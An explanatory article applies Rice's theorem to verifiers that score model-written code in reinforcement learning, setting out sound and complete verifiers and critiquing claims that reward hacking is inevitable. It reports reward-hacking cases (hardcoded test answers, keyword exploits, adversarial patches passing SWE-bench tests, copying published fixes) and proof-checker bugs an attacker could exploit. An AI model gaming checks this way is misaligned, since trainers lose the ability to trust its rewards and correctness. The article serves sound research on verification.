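# Rice's theorem and unhackable code rewards: what undecidability does and does not rule out

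## What does Rice's theorem say, and what is a code reward?

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems an algorithm can solve. According to the theorem, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine whether it has a given behaviour, such as sorting every list correctly. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University and published it in 1953.

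A code reward is the score a language model gets during training for a program it has written. An automatic check passes or fails the program, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write programs like the ones that passed. If the check passes wrong programs, the model can learn to write them. The check is an algorithm that examines programs, so Rice's theorem limits how good it can be, and how much depends on the exact wording of the theorem.

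### The statement

A program takes an input and either returns an output or runs forever. Two programs compute the same function if, on every input, they return the same output or both run forever. Their text and speed can differ completely, so a slow sorting program and a fast one compute the same function.

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on the function a program computes. In *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, Brossard (2026) requires that whenever two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. "Returns 0 on input 0", an example from the University of Bristol's lecture notes *Rice's theorem*, is semantic. "Contains a while loop" is not, because a programmer can rewrite the loop as a recursive call without changing any output. "Finishes within a second" is not semantic either.

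A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Halting on every input is an example. The property of computing a function that some program computes is trivial because every program has it, so an algorithm can decide it by always printing "yes".

Let P be any non-trivial semantic property of programs in a general-purpose language, meaning a language in which one can write any algorithm. Rice's theorem is that P is undecidable, which means that no algorithm halts on every program and outputs "yes" if the program has P and "no" if it does not.

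Rice (1953) originally stated the theorem in terms of sets of whole numbers whose members a program can list one after another. It appears in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* as a corollary that no non-trivial class of such sets is decidable from the programs that list them. Rice explains informally that no general method can get any information about the set from the program, then qualifies this in the next sentence: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

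### The halting problem

The proof of Rice's theorem relies on an older result, that no algorithm solves the halting problem. The problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give the standard proof in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* If a procedure H solved the problem, we could write a program q that takes a program p as input and uses H to find out whether p halts when run on its own text. We would make q loop forever if p would halt, and halt at once if p would loop. When run on its own text, q would then halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

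Neither the halting problem nor the proof that it is undecidable appears in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, though textbooks usually credit the result to it. Turing designed machines that run forever, printing the digits of a number, and proved that no algorithm can tell whether such a machine will keep printing digits. Hamkins and Nenu find the halting argument in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They think Turing deserves qualified credit because his paper supplied the ideas.

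### The proof, for a program that sorts

A specification is a precise statement of the outputs a program must give on all permitted inputs. For sorting, the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Without the "same items" requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. A program is correct if it meets its specification. Correctness for sorting is semantic, because it depends only on the program's inputs and outputs, and non-trivial, because some programs sort and others do not.

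Suppose, then, that an algorithm D decides whether a program sorts every list. Take any machine M, that is, any program with its input already built in, and write a new program T that works as follows:

1. Receive a list.
2. Run M, and throw away whatever it outputs.
3. Sort the list by some standard method and return it.

If M halts, T gets past the second step and sorts every list, so D outputs "yes". If M runs forever, T never reaches the third step and returns nothing on any list, so D outputs "no". We could therefore find out whether M halts by writing out T's text and giving it to D, without running T. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so D does not exist.

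The third step can use any other behaviour in place of sorting, as long as a program that never returns anything lacks the property. If such a program has the property, the same argument works on the opposite property, and an algorithm that decided one would also decide the other.

Brossard avoids even that case split by starting from a different unsolvable problem, that of deciding whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For each equation, two programs search for a solution. If they find one, the first goes on to behave like a program with property P and the second like a program without it. If no solution exists, both search forever, so they compute the same function and any procedure that decides P must give them the same verdict. Comparing the two verdicts would therefore settle whether the equation has a solution. The proof assistant Rocq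 has checked this argument, which leaves very little room to dispute the theorem itself, as opposed to how people apply it.

### What the proof needs from D

The proof requires D to handle all programs, including unusual ones like T, which runs an arbitrary machine that has nothing to do with sorting before it sorts. If D only had to judge a collection of programs that excluded every such T, we couldn't use its verdicts to learn whether a machine halts.

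The argument also requires D to always answer. A weaker procedure can take T, run the M inside it, output "yes" if M stops, and otherwise keep running. This procedure is never wrong about T, but it doesn't solve the halting problem, because however long it has run without answering, M might still stop. The argument doesn't rule out a procedure that may output "unsure" either, since such a procedure can output "unsure" on every T.

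Finally, D has to be right every time. A procedure that always outputs "no" will halt, but its answer on T is the same whether M halts or not.

Some properties are undecidable even among programs that always halt. Rice proved a companion result for functions that always return a value, where the property concerns the set of values they produce. A small change to T shows that correctness at sorting is also undecidable for such programs. Given a list of n items, the new T runs M for n steps. If M has stopped by then, T returns an empty list, and otherwise it sorts the list. This T always halts, and it sorts every list exactly when M never stops. Some simpler properties do become decidable when every program halts. For example, one can find out whether a program returns 0 on input 0 by running it.

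### From a verdict to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. The model being trained is called the policy, and one can treat it as a probability distribution over the programs it may output for a task. A verifier is any procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects a program. It can be a test suite, a proof checker, a static analyser (which examines a program's text without running it) or another language model acting as a judge. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) write the verdict as a number, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Training raises the average of this number, which is the probability that the verifier accepts the policy's program.

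For repair tasks in real software, the verifier is usually a test script. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the group behind Alibaba's language models produces these scripts in bulk. A pipeline takes a bug fix from GitHub, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its broken state. It then builds a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The team uses the script only if it fails on the broken project and passes on the repaired one. This check establishes that the script returns the right result for those two versions of the project, but not for any others.

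*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains how the verifier's verdict changes the policy under Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training algorithm. The policy writes several programs for the same task. The algorithm takes each program's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the policy writes eight programs and two pass, the average is 0.25. The two that passed score about +1.7 and the six that failed about −0.6, so training makes the first two more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. The calculation has no term for whether a program is actually correct, so, as Gupta and Joshi point out, the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

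A false acceptance is a wrong program that the verifier accepts, and a false rejection is a correct program that it rejects. Errors of either kind often do little harm if they are random. In one experiment in the survey, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the trainers had flipped the reward on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger can do much more harm. When a checker on arithmetic tasks had a flaw that rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw.

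The second result is a case of reward hacking, which means gaining reward without doing the intended task. (Joar Skalse and colleagues have a stricter, formal definition of when a reward is unhackable.) In reward hacking, reward usually rises while correctness falls. Suppose 40% of a policy's programs are correct, another 10% are wrong but accepted by the verifier, and the verifier accepts every correct program. The average reward is 0.5. If training changes those shares to 30% and 50%, the average reward rises to 0.8 even though fewer of the policy's programs are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone, however complete, because the record would look the same if every accepted program were correct.

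The Qwen Team treats reward hacking as a special case of false acceptance. That fits most examples, but not quite the team's own, in which a model finds the published fix on the internet and submits it. The submitted program may be entirely correct, and a verifier that looks only at the program cannot detect that the model skipped the work.

### Sound and complete verifiers

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a study that trains a model on formally verified programs, uses sets to define when a verifier is sound and when it is complete. For a problem x, let Y be the set of correct programs and Z the set of programs that the verifier accepts. The verifier is sound for x if Z ⊆ Y, meaning that every program it accepts is correct. It is complete for x if Y ⊆ Z, meaning that it accepts every correct program. A false acceptance is a program in Z but not in Y, and a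 false rejection is a program in Y but not in Z. A verifier is sound overall if it is sound for every problem, and complete overall if it is complete for every problem.

Their example of an unsound verifier is a test suite for a program that should determine whether a whole number n is prime. The suite's only test checks that the program returns True for 3. The one-line program `return n == 3` passes, but it is wrong about every prime except 3. More tests would catch this program, but for any finite list of tests, another program can pass by storing the expected answers and returning False for everything else.

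Reinforcement learning papers and static analysis use "false positive" for opposite errors. In reinforcement learning papers, a false positive is a wrong program that passes. In static analysis, "positive" means that the tool has raised an alarm, as slides from a University of Washington course explain. A false positive is therefore an alarm about a correct program, and a wrong program that passes is a false negative.

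A verifier may have both virtues, one of them or neither:

| | Complete | Not complete |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Accepts exactly the correct programs | Accepts only correct programs, but misses some |
| **Not sound** | Accepts every correct program, and some wrong ones | Makes errors in both directions |

Most real test suites belong in the bottom right corner. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects, each with its own tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model attack 49 of them with patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the problem. On 22.4% of the tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the project's own fix. With a stronger attacker, the figure was 57.8%. A patch that behaves differently is not always wrong, but in 21.8% of tasks the stronger attacker's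 accepted patch differed from the project's fix on an input that the task description mentions.

The same benchmark also has false rejections. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed, and that in 35.5% of them the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected working solutions. One test suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Because the company picked tasks that a model kept failing, the share across all 500 tasks is presumably lower.

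A complete but unsound verifier is easy to build. It runs a program on some test inputs with a time limit, rejects the program if any output breaks the specification, and accepts it otherwise, even if the program runs out of time. This verifier never rejects a correct program. The Washington slides call such a tool a linter, and its two possible outputs are "program is wrong" and "program might be right". An ordinary test suite is not complete, because it fails programs that time out, and a correct program may be slow.

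A verifier that rejects everything is the extreme case of soundness without completeness. The useful cases are program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, whose outputs amount to "program is right" and "program might be wrong". *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that these tools turn a program and its specification into a list of logical statements, and an automatic solver tries to prove them all. A successful proof covers every input, not just the few in a test suite. The solver usually needs proof annotations, which are extra facts written into the program. For a loop that searches an array for a value, one such fact is that none of the items already passed equals that value. If the annotations are missing, the tool may reject a correct program. Wilf and colleagues describe adding them as converting a program in Y but outside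 Z into one inside Z.

That leaves the top left corner, where Z = Y and the verifier is both sound and complete. A verifier always halts, so one that accepted exactly the correct programs would decide correctness. For sorting, it would be the algorithm D from the proof. Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier for any specification that depends only on inputs and outputs and that some programs meet and others do not, provided that the verifier has to judge every program in a general-purpose language. The theorem does not rule out the other three combinations.

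## How is the theorem used to argue that code rewards will always be hackable?

No verifier can be both sound and complete for all programs, which can seem to imply that a model trained on a code reward will always find a way to cheat. Several writers use Rice's theorem to argue for something like this, but their conclusions vary widely in strength, and most of them are not writing about training rewards.

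### The argument in print

The clearest case involving rewards is a footnote in the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon*, which cites Rice's theorem as independent support for the paper's claim that "a perfect verifier is not a realistic target." This is a fair use of the theorem if "perfect" means sound and complete for every program.

The team also makes a much stronger claim, that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective". It argues that users never write down everything they want, and often can't state an expectation until they see a program that violates it. Tests and judges therefore only approximate what users want, and a model trained hard against the approximation learns to exploit the difference. This argument doesn't depend on computability. It would hold even if correctness were decidable, because an algorithm that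 decides correctness still needs a specification.

*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends the theorem to lecturers as a way to discuss products that review code or verify "aligned" behaviour in AI systems. It concludes from the theorem that "their guarantees can never be total". This is true if it means that no tool gives the right verdict on every program. But a sound program verifier accepts a program only if the program meets its specification on every input, and in that sense the guarantee is total.

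*Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses undecidability to argue that no efficient check of code quality can exist. The paper is about watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's output that reveal that a machine wrote it. Earlier work had proved that an attacker can remove any watermark, assuming among other things a "quality oracle", an efficient way to check that an altered answer is still good. Zhang and colleagues object that no such oracle can exist for code, because even for the request "Generate a program that halts", it would have to solve the halting problem.

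They then argue that a more limited oracle, with time limits and generated tests, would still take at least as much work as writing the program. One of their examples is EvalPlus, which extends existing test suites. For each task, it uses a strong model to generate about 30 inputs and then spends up to an hour generating 1,000 more. Another system, CodeT, generates 100 tests and about 50 candidate solutions per task and checks them against one another.

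This second argument is about engineering and doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. It is also weaker for training than for watermarks, because a training run can use one task's tests to score many programs, while an attacker may face a new request every time. The attack that Zhang and colleagues propose needs no oracle, because it only makes changes known to preserve behaviour, such as renaming variables.

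The number of tests needed depends on how rare the errors are. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) acknowledges that exact program equivalence is undecidable, then calculates how reliably random tests detect differences instead. If two programs disagree on a share δ of inputs, the chance that m random tests all miss the difference is (1 − δ)^m. With 500 tests, the chance of missing a difference that affects 1% of inputs is about 0.7%, but the chance of missing one that affects one input in a million is 99.95%.

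*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) responds to the theorem in a similar way. It counts two functions as equivalent if they disagree on at most a small share ε of inputs, and checks this with a finite sample. The check assumes that the tests are random and that the program doesn't depend on them. When the check is used as a reward, the second assumption can fail, because a policy that trains for a long time against the same tests can learn to fit them.

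### The chore scheduler

Basak (2026), in *This tiny piece of math prevents perfect coding agents*, gives the example of a program that divides chores among three roommates, Alice, Bob and Cara, assigning one chore a day. The program has four rules: nobody does the same chore twice in a row, people with fewer chores so far get higher priority, anyone who has just had a chore gets a cooldown, and some people are unavailable on certain days.

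To assign a chore, the program removes anyone who is unavailable and sorts the rest by cooldown, then by total chores done. It then picks the first person on the list who didn't do that chore last time. The program passes all 12 of its tests, but over 63 simulated days it gives Alice 28 chores, Bob 26 and Cara 9, when an equal split would be 21 each.

Basak sees this as an example of Rice's theorem. Whether a scheduler is fair is a semantic property, so no algorithm can decide it for arbitrary programs. Basak describes this as a limit on coding agents that better models and more computing power will never remove, but says it also applies to human reviewers and leaves plenty of useful work possible.

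The general statement is right if we define "fair" precisely, but it doesn't explain why the tests missed the problem. The tests cover workload balancing, among other things, but they all pass, so none of them can have required a roughly even split over nine weeks. The rules don't clearly require one either, because they don't specify whether the cooldown or the total matters more. The code puts the cooldown first and uses the total only to break ties, so Cara's low total has little effect. Basak puts much of the blame on Cara being unavailable from Monday to Wednesday, but she was still free on 36 of the 63 days and could have done 18 chores without working two days in a row.

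An algorithm also easily found the fault. The simulation counts everyone's chores and prints a warning that the result is unfair because the totals are too far apart. If Basak had added this check as a thirteenth test, the scheduler would have failed it.

Even a verifier that could solve undecidable problems would have accepted the scheduler, because by Basak's own account the scheduler follows all four rules, and none of them requires an even split. Basak comes close to saying this when locating the hard problems in the "gap between specification and intent". But Rice's theorem is about deciding whether programs have a given property, and doesn't cover the choice of the property.

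### Replies to the argument

Two days after Basak's essay appeared, Hacker News users had much the same dispute in the thread *--dangerously-skip-reading-code* (2026), about a blog post by Facundo Olano. Olano had described, without endorsing it, a way of working in which nobody reads the code and automatic checks ensure that it meets a written specification. A user called soraminazuki replied that there is already a mathematical proof that this is impossible.

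Another user, mjd, pointed out that people write useful programs in languages such as Lean, where every program must come with a proof that it halts. A third, wizzwizz4, argued that people want programs that a human can understand, and that anyone who understands why a program works can in principle prove that it does. Soraminazuki answered that the halting problem has no exception for human-comprehensible programs. This reply is reasonable as long as nobody defines exactly which programs are human-comprehensible.

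Wizzwizz4 then argued that Rice's theorem rules out a line exactly between the programs that have a property and those that don't, but not a line "slightly to one side" of it. Such a line would misjudge some strange programs but could still be right about all the ones we care about. The theorem doesn't prevent a verifier from judging all of those correctly, but whether one can is an open question in any given case.

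Soraminazuki also asked how an algorithm could check code against a specification in ordinary language without "hoping for the best". Wizzwizz4 conceded that such specifications often aren't specifications at all, because interpreting them takes context that the computer lacks. A user called lefra, who had done formal verification of hardware, added that writing the formal specification is much harder than writing the code. Both problems are serious obstacles to a good code reward, but neither comes from undecidability.

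An older forum post, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, applies the theorem to AI systems that study one another's source code. One commenter replies that this reasoning "proves too much", since it would imply that nobody can show anything about any program. The commenter notes that the type checkers in languages such as Idris and Coq (now Rocq) routinely establish that programs halt.

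### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets out the whole argument from Rice's theorem to inevitable reward hacking. Put together, it would go like this:

1. Correctness is undecidable.
2. A code reward is an algorithm.
3. So no code reward matches correctness on all programs. *This is valid.*
4. So every code reward pays for some wrong program. *This needs the premise that the verifier accepts every correct program.*
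5. So training will find such a program. *This needs the premise that the policy is likely enough to write one, and that training then favours it over correct programs.*
6. So the reward hacks that people observe come from undecidability. *This needs the premise that no algorithm could have caught those hacks without rejecting correct programs.*

Step 3 applies Rice's theorem to verifiers, and we can strengthen it. If a verifier were wrong about only finitely many programs, we could add a list of those programs with the right verdicts and get a perfect verifier, which is impossible. So every verifier is wrong about infinitely many programs, and correcting its mistakes one at a time will never make it perfect. This refutes the opposite exaggeration in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026): "In mathematics and code the verifier is exact."

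Step 4 doesn't follow, because the infinitely many mistakes could all be false rejections, as they are for a verifier that rejects everything. But if a verifier accepts every correct program, all its mistakes are false acceptances, so step 4 does follow.

The conclusion of step 4 is usually true for ordinary test suites anyway, because a program can pass them by storing the expected answers. This doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, and it would be a problem even if correctness were decidable.

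The difficulty with step 5 is that a wrong program can exist without the policy ever writing it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) observes that the theorem "only states that no decider exists". Suppose a policy writes 100 million programs during training, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong but accepted. The chance that it ever writes such a program is then about 1 in 10,000. If the chance per program is one in a million, it will write about a hundred. The real calculation is harder, because rewarding one program makes similar ones more likely, so the odds change during training. It depends on the model, the tasks and the verifier, and Rice's theorem contains no information about any of them.

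In Rajan's audit, even a language model that was trying to exploit the tests found no way to do so on many tasks. Writing a hack once also doesn't mean that hacks will displace correct programs during training, since correct programs earn the same reward. Moya and colleagues work out the conditions under which training raises the verifier's reward while lowering correctness, and those conditions do not always hold.

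They do hold in some experiments. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports training a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened verifiers. In every replication run, training with one of these verifiers gave the model a lower true reward than a control trained on the exact verifier, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Trainers can also intervene. When the Qwen Team penalised suspicious behaviour during training, the share of attempts that passed by a suspected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%.

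Step 6 is the least plausible. For any finite collection of hacks, an algorithm that contains a list of them can reject them all without rejecting any correct program. Undecidability only arises for infinite collections of programs. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) denies this and claims that the limit still applies to a single fixed program. But the question is decidable for a single program, because either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. We may not know which, and finding out may be very hard.

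A list of known hacks is no use against new ones. A more charitable version of step 6 is that no practical verifier could have caught the hacks in advance. That may be true of some of them, but one has to show it case by case. For example, the primality test `return n == 3` would have failed if the suite had also tested 5.

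## Can a verifier still avoid ever accepting a wrong program?

Yes, a verifier can still be sound if it rejects some correct programs, because Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete. Every specification has a sound verifier, and some sound verifiers accept a very wide range of programs.

### From rejecting everything to checking proofs

The simplest sound verifier rejects every program, so it never accepts a wrong one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no algorithm for gating changes to an AI agent can approve every improvement and nothing else, but this doesn't rule out a gate that approves nothing.

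A more useful verifier stores the text of one sorting program that we know to be correct and accepts only an exact copy of that text. This verifier is sound and always halts, and a policy can earn its reward by writing that program. If the verifier also ignores comments, it accepts infinitely many texts. A verifier that accepts whatever either of two sound verifiers accepts is also sound.

A verifier of this kind rewards only solutions that someone has already checked. To accept new ones, the verifier can require a proof that each program meets the specification. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier statements by a fixed rule. A proof checker goes through the list once, checks each step, and halts. If the axioms are true and the rules derive only true statements from true ones, the verifier accepts only correct programs.

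Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. An algorithm can check every possible text, shortest first, to see whether it is a valid proof. This search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it never ends. For any reasonable proof system, it is undecidable whether a given program has a proof, so no algorithm can always tell whether the search will end.

The proof of Rice's theorem used a program T that runs a machine M and then sorts its input. If M stops after 1,000 steps, a proof that T sorts can list those steps and then show that the sorting method works. If M never stops, T doesn't sort anything, so no valid proof exists. The checker rejects T if it isn't given a proof, whether or not M halts, so we can't use a rejection to find out whether M halts.

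Program verifiers such as Dafny, Verus and Nagini (which checks Python programs) search as well as check, because the solver has to find whatever the proof annotations leave out. The search needs a time limit so that the verifier always halts. Ma and colleagues allow 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 for Nagini, and treat a timeout as a failure to verify. Each tool is therefore a partial verifier that leaves some programs undecided, and those programs earn no reward when the tool is used as a reward function. A time limit can't make the verifier accept a wrong program, but it can make it reject a correct one that might pass on a faster computer.

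None of this requires a weak programming language. Verus handles only a subset of Rust, but Wilf and colleagues point out that Rust is general-purpose in the sense Rice's theorem requires.

### Linear search with and without its invariants

Ma and colleagues illustrate proof annotations with a program that looks for a value x in an array a. The program returns a position i, and the specification has three requirements:

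1. i is at least 0 and at most the length of the array.
2. If i is less than the length, the item at position i is x.
3. No item before position i is x.

Positions start at 0, so the program must return the first position of x, or the array's length if x is absent. In simplified notation, the program is:

```
i = 0
while i < length(a):
    invariant A: i is between 0 and length(a)
    invariant B: none of the first i items is x
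    if a[i] equals x: return i
    i = i + 1
return i
```

The two invariants are there for the verifier and have no effect when the program runs. The array may have any length, so the verifier can't go through the loop one pass at a time. Instead, it proves that each invariant holds when the loop starts and that every pass preserves it. It can then use the invariants as facts in the rest of the proof.

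At the start, i is 0, so there are no earlier items and both invariants hold. If a pass reaches the line that increases i, the item at position i was not x, so invariant B still holds for the new i. The old i was less than the length, so the new i is at most the length, and invariant A still holds.

The program can return in two places. If it returns inside the loop, the item at position i is x, and no earlier item is x, by invariant B. If the loop runs to the end, i is no longer less than the length, so it equals the length, by invariant A. The second requirement then doesn't apply, and the third is the same as invariant B. The verifier has proved all three requirements for every array and every x, so it accepts the program.

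If we delete the two invariants, the program does the same thing on every input, but the verifier no longer has any facts about the items the loop has passed. It can't prove the third requirement, so it rejects the program. Restoring the two lines fixes this false rejection.

A verifier checks the text of a program, and many different programs compute the same function. A rejection therefore doesn't mean the function is wrong, or even that the verifier will reject every program that computes it. A policy can often get credit for a correct algorithm by adding annotations or writing it in a way that makes the proof easier.

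How often this works depends on the programs and on who writes the annotations. Ma and colleagues removed all the annotations from correct programs in DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and asked models to restore a working proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 90.7% of the test programs and Claude Opus 4.7 on 95.4%. Those programs all had a known proof, so the rate for correct programs in general may be lower. Nagini needed no annotations to prove 243 of the 500 formal models of real Python bug fixes in SWE-Proof.

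### What a sound verifier guarantees about reward

Let r be a policy's average reward, which is the probability that the verifier accepts its program, and let s be its true success rate, the probability that its program is correct. The two differ only because of the verifier's errors:

s = r + (probability of a false rejection) − (probability of a false acceptance)

A sound verifier has no false acceptances, so the last term is zero and

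s ≥ r.

The policy is at least as good as its reward indicates. This holds for every policy, including one that has trained for a long time against the verifier or is deliberately trying to fool it, because the proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its programs. In particular, a policy that always gets full reward (r = 1) always writes correct programs (s = 1).

The same is true of any batch of programs. If a policy writes eight programs and the verifier accepts two, at least two are correct. Estimating how the policy will do on its next thousand programs still involves sampling error, and a perfect score on one batch doesn't prove r is exactly 1.

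Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier's errors by two rates, the share of wrong programs it accepts and the share of correct programs it rejects. For a sound verifier, the first rate is zero. If the second rate is m, a policy with true success rate s receives an average reward of r = (1 − m)s. For example, if a sound verifier rejects a fifth of a policy's correct programs and gives an average reward of 0.6, the policy's true success rate is 0.75.

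But m can change during training. Suppose 90% of a policy's programs are correct at first, but the verifier can prove only 40% of the policy's programs correct. After training, 60% are correct and the verifier can prove that all of those are. The reward has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, while true success has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. The inequality holds before and after training, so a sound verifier guarantees a minimum level of success but not that success rises with reward.

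The inequality also requires the verifier to give no reward to a program it doesn't accept. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training with a reward that gives partial credit to programs that build but fail verification. The final model's average reward was 0.752 on training samples and 0.539 on validation problems. Because of the partial credit, we can't conclude that the verifier accepted 53.9% of the validation programs, and the paper cautions that its reward curves don't by themselves establish an improvement at verification.

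Partial credit weakens the guarantee without necessarily destroying it. If an accepted program earns 1 and a rejected one earns at most c, where c is less than 1, then

s ≥ (r − c) / (1 − c).

With c = 0.5, an average reward of 0.75 guarantees a success rate of at least 50%, but an average reward of 0.5 does not guarantee any successes. A simpler option is to report separately how many programs the verifier accepts, as Ma and colleagues do.

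Ordinary tests provide no such minimum. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests reward verifiers by generating answers that might fool them, calls the difference r − s the "reward-correctness gap". A sound verifier never has a positive gap. However, finding no false acceptances in an experiment doesn't establish that a verifier is sound, because soundness is a claim about all programs and needs a proof. The paper notes that the zero error rate of its own strict verifiers applies only to the cases it generated.

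### The correct programs that a sound verifier misses

A sound verifier for sorting must reject some correct sorting programs, and we can compute one of them from the verifier's text. The proof uses T(M), the always-halting version of T. T(M) runs a machine M for as many steps as the input has items, returns an empty list if M stops within those steps, and otherwise sorts the input. It is correct exactly when M never stops.

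Let V be any sound verifier for sorting. Write a program Q that takes the text of a program p and does the following:

1. Let M be the machine that runs p on p's own text, and write out T(M).
2. Give T(M) to V.
3. Stop if V accepts, and loop forever if V rejects.

Now let M\* be the machine that runs Q on Q's own text, and let T\* be T(M\*). M\* writes out T\* and runs V on it. If V accepted T\*, M\* would stop, and T\* would return an empty list whenever its input was long enough. V would then have accepted a wrong program, which is impossible because V is sound. So V rejects T\*. M\* then loops forever, so T\* sorts every list and is a correct program that V rejects.

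We can now add T\* to V as a special case. Because T\* is correct, the new verifier is still sound, and it makes one fewer false rejection. But the same construction gives another correct program that the new verifier misses. We can keep adding missed programs forever, and each new verifier will still miss one. Automating the process doesn't help, because a sound verifier that made all these additions would still be an algorithm, and we could apply the construction to it.

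The argument for sorting also works for any function f that some program computes on every input, if we replace "sort the list" with "compute f" and the empty list with any wrong output. *Recursion Theory; More Advanced Topics*, a set of lecture notes, defines a set as productive if a single algorithm can take any procedure that lists only members of the set and compute a member that the procedure leaves out. The programs that compute f form a productive set. A verifier that never accepts a wrong program gives us such a procedure, since we can go through all texts in order and list the ones it accepts.

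The idea comes from the logician Emil Post's 1944 paper *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers*. Post considered statements of the form "the number n is in the set that these instructions generate". He showed how to take any mechanical method that lists only false statements of this kind and compute a false statement that it misses. Adding that statement to the list gives a better method, but the new method misses another false statement. Post saw this as a general form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and concluded that "every symbolic logic is incomplete and extendible".

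Post also noted a limitation that applies to verifiers too. The construction produces a T\* from any verifier, but guarantees that T\* is correct only if the verifier is sound. There is no general method for telling whether a verifier is sound. If V has a bug and accepts T\*, then T\* is wrong. So we trust T\* because we believe V is sound.

V's failure to accept T\* matters little in practice. T\* is a sorting program that spends part of its time simulating V, and anyone who wants to sort a list can use an ordinary program that V accepts. When a specification allows only one function, a policy can supply that function as long as V accepts at least one program that computes it.

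Some looser specifications allow functions for which a given sound verifier rejects every program. Suppose a program only has to return some whole number for every whole number it receives. Let V be a sound verifier for this specification, and list the programs it accepts as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, repeating the list if it is finite. Define g(n) as the output of pₙ on n, plus 1. Because V is sound, every pₙ returns an answer, so a program can compute g for every n. But g differs from each pₙ on input n, so V rejects every program that computes g, however it is written or annotated, unless someone extends V.

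### What soundness depends on

A sound verifier guarantees only that the programs it accepts meet their specification. If a sorting specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, the verifier may accept a program that always returns an empty list. The policy must also be unable to change the specification or tell the verifier to assume the conclusion, and Ma and colleagues check for both separately.

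The guarantee also covers only the program that the verifier examines. In one of their tasks, a model submits a patch to the real project along with a Nagini program that describes the bug fix. A proof about the Nagini program does not directly establish anything about the patch, so they check the patch with the project's tests.

The verifier is software and may contain bugs. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, contrasts Dafny with Lean, a proof assistant. Dafny relies on a large automatic solver with a history of bugs, while Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, that checks every finished proof. Because Lean depends on less code, there are fewer places for a soundness bug, though its proofs usually take more work to write.

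Errors can also come from parts of Dafny other than its solver. Nezamabadi (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, notes that people have found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. A compiler bug can make a program misbehave even if its proof is correct, because the computer runs the compiled version. The paper presents replacements, with machine-checked correctness proofs, for the compiler and for the part of the verifier that turns programs into logical statements. These replacements handle a subset of Dafny that includes loops, arrays and recursive method calls.

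Other bugs come from errors in translation. Some tools translate a program into a simpler language before verifying it, and if the translation is wrong, the tool can give a valid proof about a different program. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (2026) traces several reported bugs to this cause. Nagini failed to carry forward changes to static fields (variables that belong to a class as a whole), and VerCors, a verifier for concurrent programs, translated two different integer types into the same type. The paper sets out conditions that a translation must meet, and checking them could have caught these bugs.

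Even Lean's small kernel has had such bugs. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in July 2026 with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could make it accept a proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an attacker could have made the kernel accept a proof that a wrong program was correct. The recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, which uses a tool called comparator, was not vulnerable.

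Six days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for a second bug, which Ramana Kumar had discovered. This one did work against comparator. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Using two checkers therefore helps less against a policy that searches for bugs than against honest mistakes.

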